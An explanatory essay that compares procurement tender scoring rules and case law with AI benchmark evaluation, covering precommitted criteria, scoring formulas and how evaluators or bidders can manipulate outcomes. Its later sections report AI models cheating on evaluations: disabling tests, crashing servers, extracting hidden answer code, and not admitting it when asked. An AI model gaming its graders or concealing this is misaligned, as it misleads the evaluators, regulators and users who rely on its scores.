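# What procurement scoring rules teach about precommitted criteria in AI evaluation

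## What does an AI evaluation have in common with a scored tender?

A tender is a competition in which suppliers bid for a contract and a buyer picks the best bid by stated rules. Ministries, hospitals, universities and city councils buy much of what they need this way, from temporary staff to medical equipment. When price alone does not decide the winner, the buyer scores every bid and gives the contract to the one with the most points. AI evaluation tests AI models, usually by setting them tasks and scoring what they produce, and people also use these scores to make choices. Procurement researchers have studied for decades how point systems go wrong. AI evaluators face some of the same problems, and the two procedures are similar enough to compare step by step.

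### From notice to award

A buyer starts a scored tender by publishing a notice. The notice and its accompanying documents describe what the buyer wants, set minimum requirements and list the award criteria. An award criterion is a property on which the buyer compares bids, such as price, delivery time or technical quality, and its weight is its share of the total score. EU law requires public buyers to publish both the criteria and their weights. A scoring formula converts each price or quality into points. Suppliers submit sealed bids by a deadline, so that nobody can see a rival's price and undercut it. After the deadline, officials open the bids, reject any that miss a minimum requirement, score the rest and award the contract.

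A bid that fails a minimum requirement is excluded before scoring, whatever its other merits. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017) explain in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* that among the remaining bids, strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, so a bid with a quality score of 0% can still win if it is cheap enough. They collected 382 tenders that public organisations ran in 2011 and 2012. The median number of bidders was four, and the median weight on price was 50%, with a range of 20% to 95%.

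The usual way to combine the criteria is the weighted sum. The buyer gives each bid a score on every criterion, multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

In *The Effects of Full Transparency in Supplier Selection*, Telgen and Schotanus illustrate this with a buyer who weights price at 40% and delivery time at 60% and receives three bids. In one of the formulas they try, every bid starts with 40 points for price and 60 for delivery, then loses one point for every €500 in price and one for every week of delivery time.

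| Supplier | Price | Delivery time | Price points | Delivery points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,200 | 18 weeks | 31.6 | 42 | 73.6 |
| 2 | €4,500 | 15 weeks | 31.0 | 45 | 76.0 |
| 3 | €4,750 | 13 weeks | 30.5 | 47 | 77.5 |

Supplier 3 wins. Under the formula, delivery one week sooner is worth €500 to this buyer, and Supplier 3 charges only €250 more than Supplier 2 to deliver two weeks sooner. The weights alone do not determine that value. With the same bids and the same weights of 40 and 60, Supplier 1 or Supplier 2 wins under other formulas in the example.

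This formula is absolute, meaning that a bid's points depend on that bid alone. Under relative scoring, they also depend on the other bids. For instance, the cheapest bid might get all 40 price points and a bid at twice that price 20. Relative formulas make up 24 of the 38 that Stilger and colleagues gathered from the literature and from practice. Procurement writers also call these formulas "scoring rules", but they differ from the proper scoring rules used for probability forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecaster does best on average by reporting calibrated probabilities.

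### The same steps in a benchmark

The closest equivalent to a scored tender in AI is the benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a standard definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that represent a task or ability and are shared by a research community to compare methods. SWE-bench, which tests coding, is a typical example. For each item, the model receives the code of a real program and a report of a fault, which it must repair. The evaluator runs software tests on the repaired program, and the model's score is the share of faults it fixed.

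A procurement officer would recognize the order of work in an AI evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, tells evaluators to decide first why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. They then choose benchmarks and write a protocol that fixes the test items, prompt format and scoring. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), follows much the same sequence and adds a final stage of analysis and reporting.

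The international guidance allows evaluators to refine a scoring rubric for open-ended answers after looking at early outputs, provided they document each change. A public buyer who rewrote the marking scheme after reading the first few bids would risk a legal challenge. Evaluators have a better reason to make changes, because a rubric written before they see any outputs may not cover the answers that models actually give. Under the guidance, they should also refine the rubric on different items from those used for the reported result.

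The metric in an AI evaluation corresponds to the scoring formula in a tender, and evaluators have as much choice in setting it. Suppose a model gets five tries at a task and succeeds once. It scores 1 if the evaluator credits any success, 0.2 if the evaluator averages the tries, and 0 if the evaluator goes by the majority.

An evaluator needs an aggregation rule to turn many task scores into one number. A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer simulation of the AI market in which benchmarks use weighted sums, like a scored tender. Each developer's system has a level in six capabilities, including reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark has a weight for each capability. The measured score is the weighted sum plus some noise. No developer or user in the simulation can see the true weights.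 The weights in real benchmarks are often not much clearer. A mathematics test with eighty algebra questions and twenty geometry questions puts 80% of the weight on algebra, whether or not anyone chose that weighting.

The scores are then used either in a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models, or against a pass mark, a threshold that triggers a decision. Dave and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all tied deployment decisions to their own capability thresholds. A pass mark resembles the minimum requirement in a tender. But a supplier who wants a contract always wants more points, while a developer who wants to release a model is better off scoring below a threshold that marks a dangerous capability.

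| Scored tender | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Evaluator |
| Supplier | Developer |
| Bid | Model, with its prompts and settings |
| Award criterion | Task or benchmark |
| Weight | Share of a task or benchmark in the overall score, often implicit |
| Scoring formula | Metric, such as the share of tasks solved |
| Weighted sum | Aggregation rule |
| Evaluation committee | Grader: an answer key, a program, a person or another model |
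| Minimum requirement | Pass mark |
| Award | Place on a leaderboard, or a decision to release |

*On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), a study of leaderboards for large AI models, breaks a benchmark into task, protocol, raw dataset, ground truth (the right answers) and metrics. Tender documents have something like the task, protocol and metrics, but no dataset or right answers, because a supplier describes what it will deliver, while a model has to produce something during the evaluation.

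In a tender, the questions are public and the competitors' answers stay sealed until the opening. An AI evaluator often has to keep the questions secret, because a model trained on them can score well through memorization.

A bid is also a promise, and the buyer can hold the supplier to it. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning supplier after the first delivery because the product lacked a promised feature. A high benchmark score creates no such obligation for the developer to the people who later use the model.

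### Who can cheat

In both tenders and AI evaluations, the evaluator can adjust the scoring rule to favour one competitor. A buyer with a favourite supplier can do this by leaving details of the formula open until the bids are in. Telgen and Schotanus prove that, under a fairly mild assumption about the bids, such a buyer can make any supplier win. AI evaluators have similar freedom and sometimes a motive, since some take money from, or sell services to, the companies whose models they test.

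A benchmark can favour a company even if nobody changes the scores afterwards. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a model in which companies put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards what they already do well. In the model, the return on that effort grows with the benchmark's stakes and with how open its design is to outside influence.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an uncomfortably close relationship between an evaluator and a developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned expert mathematicians to write very hard problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid for the work. The two kept their partnership quiet until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised its FrontierMath result. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft conclude that such behaviour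 invalidates the whole idea of AI evaluation. That seems too strong, as they give no evidence that OpenAI did train on the problems or that Epoch AI favoured it. But while the partnership was secret, outsiders could not take it into account when they judged the benchmark.

The developer can work on raising the score instead of improving the ability being tested. *The Benchmark Ceiling* treats genuine quality and benchmark-specific optimisation as separate investments, and a company can invest more in either. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Milder versions are harder to condemn. A developer who picks training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks has leaked no questions, but the model's score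 may still rise more than its general skill at repairing software. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) treats the gaming of self-reported leaderboards as established fact.

Suppliers can game a scored tender, much as developers can game an AI evaluation by training a model for the test. Under relative scoring, where each bid's points depend on the other bids, a supplier can ask a friendly firm to submit an extra bid solely to shift everyone's points, which is a form of bid rigging. The extra bid distorts the comparison without changing the quality of the supplier's own offer, whereas training for the test distorts the measurement of the model itself.

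Finally, the model under test can exploit the grader, even if its developer hasn't told it to. Hamin and Edelman, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of past evaluations and found models that switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass. In security tasks, some models crashed the target server instead of breaking in through a particular flaw, as the task required. Hamin and Edelman define this kind of cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. They traced few successes to cheating, at most about one record in twenty on any benchmark, though they give their counts as lower bounds. Attempts may be far more common than successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat, and that models did not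 reliably admit it when asked.

Procurement has no experience with a submission that can change its own score. A bid is a document, which may contain lies but can't alter the committee's marks, so buyers have never needed a rule against this. That limits what AI evaluators can borrow from procurement. Publishing the formula in advance restrains an evaluator who has a favourite, but it doesn't stop a model that has found a way to switch off the tests, and it may help a developer who wants to train for the score.

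### One award, or a standing target

A buyer holds a tender once and one supplier wins, whereas evaluators run the same benchmark on successive models and rank them all. Developers whose models did badly come back with new ones.

Developers can learn a scoring rule through repeated evaluations even when nobody publishes it. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers start with a rough guess at each benchmark's weights, then correct it each round by comparing the score they expected with the score they got. A gap opens between benchmark scores and user satisfaction when the benchmark's weights differ from what users need and developers discover that investing for the benchmark raises scores faster than investing for users. No developer in the simulation has to intend to deceive anyone. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's values by hand and offer it as a source of hypotheses,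 so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure how large the effect is in the real market.

A benchmark in heavy use also shapes what companies build next. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models, as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI, with great influence on the press, the industry and academic research. It warns that developers may overfit to this one leaderboard without advancing the technology. Branford and Kraft go further and hold that benchmarks determine which types of system get built at all. The difference from procurement is partly one of degree, since a ministry that buys the same service every few years under the same formula also teaches its suppliers what to offer. But a badly weighted benchmark can do wider harm, because it can draw a whole industry's research towards the wrong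 skill rather than leave one city with the wrong printers.

The city finds out if its weights were wrong, because its own staff have to use the printers. In AI evaluation, the people who set the weights usually don't rely on the result themselves. Users pick models partly by published scores, investors and governments use them to allocate money, and regulators, who cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, act on them. If the weights were wrong, all of these people bear some of the harm, and the evaluator may hear nothing about it.

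## What must a public buyer fix before opening the bids?

Procurement law divides the rules for picking a winner into the criteria, their weights and the evaluation method, and it is much stricter about some of these than others. The evaluation method turns a bid into points using a marking scale for quality, a formula for price and the committee's way of combining them.

A legislator can require a buyer to publish a scoring rule, so that suppliers can prepare their bids around it, or only to fix the rule before opening the bids, so that nobody can choose it with a winner in mind. Fixing a marking scheme in advance and keeping it secret until the award protects against favouritism but doesn't help suppliers decide what to offer.

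### Criteria and weights in the European Union

The main EU rule is Article 67 of *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014). Unless they award on price alone, buyers must publish the weight of every criterion in the procurement documents. They may give a weight as a range with "an appropriate maximum spread". If objective reasons prevent them from setting weights, they may list the criteria in descending order of importance instead. The criteria must not give buyers unrestricted freedom of choice, and they must come with specifications that allow buyers to verify suppliers' claims. Article 67 does not require buyers to publish a marking scale or a price formula.

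A buyer that publishes only part of its scoring scheme can sometimes fill in the rest later. In an Italian case from 2005, which isurv's *ATI EAC* summarises, the buyer had published its criteria and listed five headings under one of them. After the bids arrived, it decided how much each heading would count. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, allowed this on three conditions. The late decision must not alter the published criteria, it must not contain anything that could have affected how suppliers prepared their bids had they known it, and the buyer must not have adopted it for reasons likely to discriminate against a bidder.

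The second condition is hard to meet because a supplier who knows that one heading counts three times as much as another will usually spend more effort on it. A buyer may split the points late only if suppliers would have written the same bids had they known the split.

The Greek town of Alexandroupolis went further, and lost when its decision was challenged. In 2004 it invited bids for a land register and town plan, and published three criteria in order of priority: experience, staff and equipment, and the ability to finish on time. After thirteen consultancies had bid, the award committee set weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and wrote a points scale for each criterion. For experience, for example, past projects worth up to €500,000 earned no points, and projects worth over €12 million earned the full 60. The winner got 78 points and the next two consortia got 72 and 70. The two runners-up argued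 that only the late weights and scales could explain the result.

In *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), the European Court of Justice ruled that a buyer cannot apply weights or sub-criteria that it did not disclose to bidders beforehand. (A sub-criterion is a component of a criterion with its own share of the points.) The directive then in force required the buyer only to list the criteria, in order of importance where possible, so the buyer in this case, Alexandroupolis, could have read it as permission to set the weights later. The Court relied instead on the principle of equal treatment, which requires that suppliers know, when they prepare their bids, all the elements the buyer will take into account and their relative importance.

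The town also made the mistake of scoring firms on whether they were fit to do the work, rather than on what they were offering. A buyer should check fitness before comparing bids. The 2014 directive has since relaxed this rule slightly, so buyers may now score the experience of the staff assigned to a contract where that experience can significantly affect the work.

### TNS Dimarso and the unpublished scale

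*Lianakis* left it unclear whether "all the elements" that suppliers must know include the evaluation method, such as the marking scale. The Court addressed that question in *TNS Dimarso* (2016), a case about a Belgian survey contract. It is the main European authority on what a buyer may withhold from suppliers.

In January 2012 the Flemish Region invited bids for a large survey of housing in Flanders, worth an estimated €1.4 million. It published two criteria, quality and price, each marked "50/100". Four firms bid. Before looking at the prices, the committee graded each bid's quality as high, satisfactory or low, a scale that the call for tenders had not mentioned.

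| Bidder | Quality | Price of basic survey | Price per 500 extra addresses | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos Belgium | High | €913,570 | €55,457 | 1 |
| Significant GfK | High | €975,520 | €57,765 | 2 |
| TNS Dimarso | High | €987,360 | €69,575 | 3 |
| New Information & Data | Low | €842,608 | €53,240 | 4 |

Three bids tied on quality, so the cheapest of the three won. The cheapest bid overall had a low quality grade and came last. No formula converted euros into points, so that bid's low price could not make up for its grade, and Dimarso could not benefit if its "high" was better than Ipsos's "high".

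Dimarso asked Belgium's highest administrative court, the Council of State, to annul the award. The *Opinion of Advocate General*, the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, records that Dimarso had expected a quality mark between 0 and 50. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Disclosure of evaluation methodology in public procurements*, Dimarso also argued that bidders who knew the scale would have realised that price would decide the award and would have written different bids.

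Suppose the committee had scored quality and price out of 50 each, giving the cheapest basic price full marks and the others proportionally fewer. Ipsos would have earned about 46 points for price and Dimarso about 43. A quality mark four points above Ipsos's would then have put Dimarso ahead, even though the published weights were the same. The Council of State listed several ordinary ways to score a price and told the Court that the choice among them could decide the outcome.

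The Court nevertheless ruled that the Flemish Region had no duty to publish its method. Neither the directive nor earlier cases required it, and an evaluation committee needs some leeway to organise its work and adapt to the circumstances. But the Court set two limits on that leeway.

To avoid any risk of favouritism, the buyer cannot, in principle, settle its evaluation method after opening the bids. But if it could not have settled the method earlier "for demonstrable reasons", it may do so even after the committee has reviewed the bids' contents. The judgment gives no example of what would qualify. An example would have helped, because a buyer who wants to favour a bidder has an incentive to find such a reason.

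The other limit is that the method must not alter the published criteria or their weights, no matter when the buyer chooses it. The Court thought the Flemish scale had probably altered them, because it could not reflect differences in quality relative to price and could make price decisive among bids with the same grade. The Court left the final finding to the Belgian court. A buyer can therefore break the law without changing the published weights, if its scale changes how much each criterion counts in practice.

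This rule protects bidders less than the one for sub-criteria. When a buyer sets the weights of sub-criteria late, the test is whether knowing them earlier could have changed anyone's bid. Under that test, Dimarso would have had a strong case about the scale itself. For the method, the Court asked only whether it changed the published weights. Many scales and formulas fit a 50/50 split, and a supplier may prepare a quite different bid for each.

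The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells has objected to similar leniency in a ruling of the EU's General Court. *How precisely must evaluation rules be described in procurement documents?* calls the ruling highly controversial because it accepted rather imprecise evaluation rules, and suggests that it might conflict with *Lianakis*. The case for leeway is better for quality than for price, because a committee may not foresee every kind of proposal but can write down a price formula before it sees any bids.

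The European Commission finished evaluating the procurement directives in October 2025 and scheduled a legislative proposal for 2026. A proposal doesn't bind buyers until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt it, so Article 67 and these judgments still apply.

### What the rules are meant to protect

The reasons given in the judgments are mostly about fairness between suppliers. Equal treatment means that bidders must be in the same position both when they write their bids and when the buyer assesses them. Transparency follows from equal treatment, since a rule that only one supplier knows gives that supplier an advantage. The Court in *Lianakis* added the aim of letting firms from other member states compete without local knowledge of what the buyer really wants. The stated reason for fixing the method before opening the bids is the risk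 of favouritism.

A buyer can satisfy all of these purposes with a foolish scoring rule, as long as it publishes the rule in good time and applies it to everyone alike. The directive does require that criteria allow effective competition and that the buyer can verify bidders' claims. But a judge who reviews an award mostly asks whether the buyer kept to its own scheme, rather than whether the scheme picked the best bid.

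### The United States

American federal buyers must publish the criteria, but they need not give numerical weights. *Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's federal purchasing rules, requires the invitation to bid to state every factor and significant subfactor that will affect the award, and their relative importance. The buyer must say at least whether all the non-price factors together are significantly more important than price, approximately equal to it or significantly less important. The buyer doesn't have to disclose the rating method.

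The US Army's supplement, in *Evaluation factors and significant subfactors*, bars buyers from using points or percentages to express relative importance, and prescribes adjectives, colours or other non-numerical ratings. The wider federal rule on evaluation, in a copy on the legal database Casemine, allows any rating method, including colours, adjectives, numbers and rankings, but requires buyers to assess bids only on the factors in the invitation.

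Often an official compares the bids without a formula, decides whether a better one is worth its higher price, and records the reasons. Americans call this a tradeoff. It avoids the odd results that a badly chosen formula can produce, but suppliers have to guess how much extra quality would justify another million dollars.

A federal agency must follow the evaluation plan it announces, according to decisions of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) collected by the contracting website Wifcon. The GAO is the congressional agency that hears many complaints about federal awards. If an invitation leaves out the relative weights, the GAO treats the factors as approximately equal. This default is useful because a buyer can't gain the right to choose the weights later by leaving them out.

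President Trump ordered a rewrite of the federal rulebook in April 2025, and it is still under way. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that virtually all agencies have adopted the interim texts. A proposed permanent rule for Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, appeared on 18 September 2026. Comments were due by 19 October, and the final version has no date. According to Edwards's comparison in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, the section on evaluation factors has moved from 15.304 to 15.104, and the new text keeps sections on debriefings and protests.

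The FAR rewrite cannot easily remove the duty to disclose the evaluation factors, because statutes require disclosure. The old regulation cites acts of Congress for the duty to state the factors and their relative importance, and Sheppard Mullin's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Tracker Analysis* cites others that limit the award decision to price and the factors in the invitation. The sentence that excuses agencies from disclosing the rating method cites no statute, so the regulators have more freedom to change it.

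Elsewhere the new text gives officials more choice. Panichelli (2026), in *Decoding a Revolution*, describes an added approach in which the buyer decides in advance to pay any fair and reasonable price for the highest technical rating, and another in which the buyer evaluates in phases and must tell bidders what they must do to advance. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) also lists oral presentations as stand-alone factors and on-the-spot consensus evaluations, and predicts that contracting officers will have more discretion in their exchanges with bidders.

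### The United Kingdom

British courts at first followed the European cases. *New case on award criteria* (2010), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the High Court confirmed *Lianakis* in Letting International's dispute with the London borough of Newham. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, has replaced the EU-derived rules for most public buyers outside Scotland.

The Act is stricter than EU law about the evaluation method but looser about weights. A buyer must describe how it will assess bids against the criteria (the "assessment methodology") and make clear whether failing any criterion disqualifies a bid. It can weight the criteria by percentage, rank them or describe their relative importance in another way, and it needs no special justification for not using percentages.

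The Act also lets a buyer refine its criteria during a competitive flexible procedure, a competition whose stages the buyer designs. The tender documents must have provided for refinement, and the buyer must make the change before it invites final bids. It cannot make a change that would have let through a supplier who dropped out at an earlier stage. The remaining bidders see the refined criteria and can respond to them, which they could not do if a committee changed its marking scheme after the final bids arrived.

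### Portugal and South Africa

Portugal's Public Contracts Code requires a buyer who uses several criteria to publish the whole evaluation model: the factors, their weights, and the mathematical expression or ordered scale that gives the points on each. Article 139 also forbids the buyer to use any data that depend, directly or indirectly, on the other bids. A buyer may therefore use an absolute formula, such as one point off for every €500, but not one that gives full marks to the cheapest bid and scores the rest against it.

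South Africa has done the opposite. The Preferential Procurement Policy Framework Act of 2000 requires buyers to give the lowest acceptable bid all the points for price and to score dearer bids in relation to it. Under regulations from 2022, price carries 80 points on contracts up to 50 million rand and 90 on larger ones. The rest go to specific social goals, such as contracting with people whom past discrimination disadvantaged. For the smaller contracts the price formula is:

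price points = 80 × (1 − (price − lowest price) / lowest price)

A bid of 11 million rand gets 72 points if the lowest bid is 10 million, but only 50 if the lowest is 8 million. The weights can also depend on the bids. When a buyer doesn't know whether a contract will fall above or below the 50 million threshold, it announces that the lowest acceptable bid will determine whether the 80-point or the 90-point system applies. A Public Procurement Act signed in July 2024 provides for the repeal of the 2000 statute.

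Portugal and South Africa both fix the price formula in advance and publish it. A Portuguese bidder can work out its points for price before it submits. A South African bidder knows the formula but cannot calculate its score, because the score depends on a rival's sealed price. Publishing a formula therefore makes the points predictable only if the formula is absolute, meaning that it does not depend on other bids. Under a relative formula, a bid with no chance of winning can also change who wins, and publishing the formula in advance does not prevent this.

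| | Criteria | Weights | Evaluation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Publish | Publish, as a figure or range; an order of importance if weighting is impossible | Fix before opening, in principle; no general duty to publish |
| United States | Publish | Publish relative importance; words are enough | No duty to publish the rating method |
| United Kingdom | Publish; limited refinement before final bids | Publish relative importance in any clear form | Describe to bidders |
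| Portugal | Publish | Publish figures | Publish in full; absolute formulas only |
| South Africa (2000 Act) | Price and announced goals | Set by law | Relative price formula set by law |

### How a losing bidder enforces the rules

A duty to fix the method in advance is worth little if nobody can check when the buyer fixed it. Public buyers in the EU must keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, but *TNS Dimarso* did not require them to deposit the method with an outsider or give it a verifiable date. A losing bidder who suspects that the committee wrote its scale after reading the bids may therefore have to prove it from the committee's own file.

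A losing bidder's challenge starts from the reasons the buyer gives. Under the 2014 directive, a bidder who made an admissible offer can ask for the winner's name and the relative advantages of the winning bid, and the buyer has 15 days to reply. Dimarso learned of the three-step scale from the award report. Sanchez-Graells, in *Tender evaluation & risk of illegally introducing new award criteria via comments*, discusses two EU cases in which losing bidders used evaluators' comments to argue that the committee had relied on unpublished criteria or weights.

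The buyer must then wait for a standstill period to end before it signs the contract. This period lasts at least ten days in the EU when the buyer sends its decision electronically, and eight working days in the United Kingdom. It exists because a judge can cancel an award decision much more easily than a contract on which work has begun. In the EU, if someone challenges the award before a court or review body of first instance, the buyer cannot sign until that body has ruled on the challenge or on an interim measure. National review bodies can set aside unlawful decisions and award damages. States cannot make damages claims too hard to bring. Sanchez-Graells's *CJEU decouples limitation periods for award challenges and for damages actions* describes a 2015 judgment that found an absolute time limit of six months after the award incompatible with EU law.

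Losing bidders for US federal contracts can request a debriefing and then protest to the agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) or the Court of Federal Claims. A prompt protest to the GAO normally halts the contract, and the GAO has 100 days to decide.

European litigation can take far longer. Dimarso sued in June 2012, two months after the Flemish Region awarded the contract for a survey due within twelve months. The Court of Justice answered the Belgian judges' question in July 2016, and those judges still had to decide whether the Region had respected its own 50/50 weights.

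## What can an evaluator do by choosing the scoring details afterwards?

A buyer who chooses the price formula after opening the bids can often choose the winner too, without changing the published criteria or weights. The three-bid tender from Telgen and Schotanus, weighted 40% on price and 60% on delivery time, is an example.

### Four formulas, three winners

The bids are again €4,200 for 18 weeks, €4,500 for 15 and €4,750 for 13, and their delivery points stay at 42, 45 and 47. Only the price formula changes. Telgen and Schotanus try four, in which p is the price of the bid:

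- Absolute linear: 40 − 0.002 × p
- Absolute curved: 40 × √((5,000 − p) / 5,000)
- Relative linear: 75 − 35 × p / lowest price
- Relative curved: 40 × lowest price / p

| Price formula | Supplier 1 (price + delivery) | Supplier 2 (price + delivery) | Supplier 3 (price + delivery) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute linear | 31.6 + 42 = 73.6 | 31.0 + 45 = 76.0 | 30.5 + 47 = 77.5 | Supplier 3 |
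| Absolute curved | 16.0 + 42 = 58.0 | 12.6 + 45 = 57.6 | 8.9 + 47 = 55.9 | Supplier 1 |
| Relative linear | 40.0 + 42 = 82.0 | 37.5 + 45 = 82.5 | 35.4 + 47 = 82.4 | Supplier 2 |
| Relative curved | 40.0 + 42 = 82.0 | 37.3 + 45 = 82.3 | 35.4 + 47 = 82.4 | Supplier 3 |

Each supplier wins under at least one formula. Some margins are tiny. Under the relative curved formula, which buyers often use, Supplier 3 wins by less than 0.04 points and would have lost if its price had been €5 higher.

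Converting the formulas into money explains the results. Supplier 2 charges €300 more than Supplier 1 to deliver three weeks sooner, which is €100 a week. Supplier 3 charges another €250 to save two more weeks, or €125 a week. So a buyer who values each week saved at less than €100 should choose Supplier 1, one who values it between €100 and €125 should choose Supplier 2, and one who values it above €125 should choose Supplier 3.

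Every price formula sets a value for a week, even if the buyer hasn't thought about it. A week is worth €120 under the relative linear formula with these bids, and €500 under the absolute linear formula. Under a curved formula, the value varies with price. It is about €90 between Suppliers 1 and 2 under the absolute curved formula, and about €127 between Suppliers 2 and 3 under the relative curved formula.

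### How to make a chosen bidder win

With straight-line formulas, a buyer can work out exactly how steep the price formula must be for a favourite to win. Suppose each bid loses *a* points per euro of price and *b* points per week of delivery time. Supplier 1, with price p₁ and delivery time q₁, beats Supplier 2 if it loses fewer points in total:

a × p₁ + b × q₁ < a × p₂ + b × q₂

Since Supplier 1 is cheaper, this rearranges to:

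a > b × (q₁ − q₂) / (p₂ − p₁)

In the example, b is 1 and the right-hand side is 3 / 300, or 0.01, so Supplier 1 beats Supplier 2 whenever the buyer deducts more than 0.01 points per euro. The comparison does not depend on the points each bid starts with. It does not depend on the weights either, because a weight only multiplies a slope that the buyer is free to change.

The same calculation for Suppliers 2 and 3 gives a threshold of 0.008. Supplier 3 wins if the slope is below 0.008, Supplier 2 wins if it is between 0.008 and 0.01, and Supplier 1 wins if it is steeper. The buyer can also choose a formula that looks legitimate. For example, 86.2 − 0.011 × p gives the three bids 40.0, 36.7 and 34.0 points for price, all within the advertised 40, and Supplier 1 wins.

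Telgen and Schotanus generalise this in two theorems. A buyer who sets the slope of an absolute formula after seeing the bids can make any supplier win, provided that the bids meet one condition (theorem 2), and the same is true of relative formulas (theorem 3). Once the bids are open, the lowest price is known, so a relative formula is just an absolute one with a different slope. With a lowest price of €4,200, the thresholds of 0.008 and 0.01 become 33.6 and 42. (The paper prints 24 instead of 42, apparently by swapping the digits.) The relative linear formula in the table has a slope of 35, which lies between these thresholds, so Supplier 2 wins under it.

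The condition is that no bid is worse on every criterion than some mixture of the other bids. Telgen and Schotanus call this the absence of convex dominance. It rules out tenders in which one bid is best on everything, because no choice of slope could make another bid win. It also rules out tenders in which a bid is worse than a mixture of its rivals, even if no single rival beats it on every criterion. Suppose Supplier 2 had asked €4,600 for its 15 weeks. Neither rival beats it on both criteria, since Supplier 1 is slower and Supplier 3 is more expensive. But a mixture of one third of Supplier 1's bid and two thirds of Supplier 3's would cost about €4,567 and take 14.7 weeks, which is better on both. Supplier 2 would now beat Supplier 1 only if a week were worth more than €133, and Supplier 3 only if a week were worth less than €75, so it can't win under any straight-line formula.

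A more inventive buyer could still make that bid win. Telgen and Schotanus suspect that some non-linear formulas don't need the condition, and a step formula shows they are right. If every bid up to €4,600 gets all 40 price points and every higher bid gets none, the totals are 82, 85 and 47, and Supplier 2 wins. The buyer could justify the step as a budget ceiling.

The theorems cover methods that add up weighted scores. Telgen and Schotanus warn that they may not hold for other methods, such as outranking, which compares bids in pairs. The theorems also treat the bids as fixed, which is realistic here because the suppliers have already submitted them. The timing rule in *TNS Dimarso* therefore matters a great deal, because a buyer who must fix the formula before opening the bids doesn't yet know which slope would help its favourite.

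### How often the formula matters in real tenders

Stilger and colleagues tested how often a buyer has this power in real tenders, which three invented bids can't show. They had 382 tenders and had gathered 38 formulas, but 11 of the formulas needed inputs that the records didn't contain, such as a reference price. They applied the other 27 to every tender and compared the results for each pair of formulas.

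Two formulas produced the same winner in 62% to 100% of the tenders, depending on the pair. They produced the same full ranking of bids in 20% to 100% of the tenders, but few pairs did so in every tender. The lowest figures for full rankings were due to two unusual formulas.

Most pairs of formulas gave the same winner most of the time, so an honest buyer who picks one ordinary formula will often get the same winner as with another. A buyer who favours one bidder can search all 27 formulas for one that makes that bidder win. One pair of formulas disagreed about the winner in 38% of the tenders, so in at least that share, about 145 tenders, such a buyer could have chosen between two or more winners. The buyer could also have adjusted the slope, as in the theorems, but the comparison didn't test this.

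The buyer wouldn't always need to search for a formula that favors a particular bid. The common relative curved formula and one of the two unusual formulas gave different winners in 33% of the tenders, and the common formula's winner was cheaper every time. An official who preferred an expensive bid would therefore know to try the unusual formula.

The suppliers in these tenders wrote their bids for the formulas in use, and many would have bid differently under another. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if buyers announced different formulas. They are a much better guide to what a buyer could do by choosing the formula after bids are submitted, because suppliers can no longer change them.

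### Eleven hours or 270

AI evaluators have a similar choice when they turn a model's attempts into scores. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle (METR, 2026). METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt all the tasks, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

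Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
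|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The estimates differ widely because a small number of long tasks determine where the curve falls below 50%. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of these tasks. If the attempts count as successes, few failures remain, and the curve crosses 50% far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

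The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would have been more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6.

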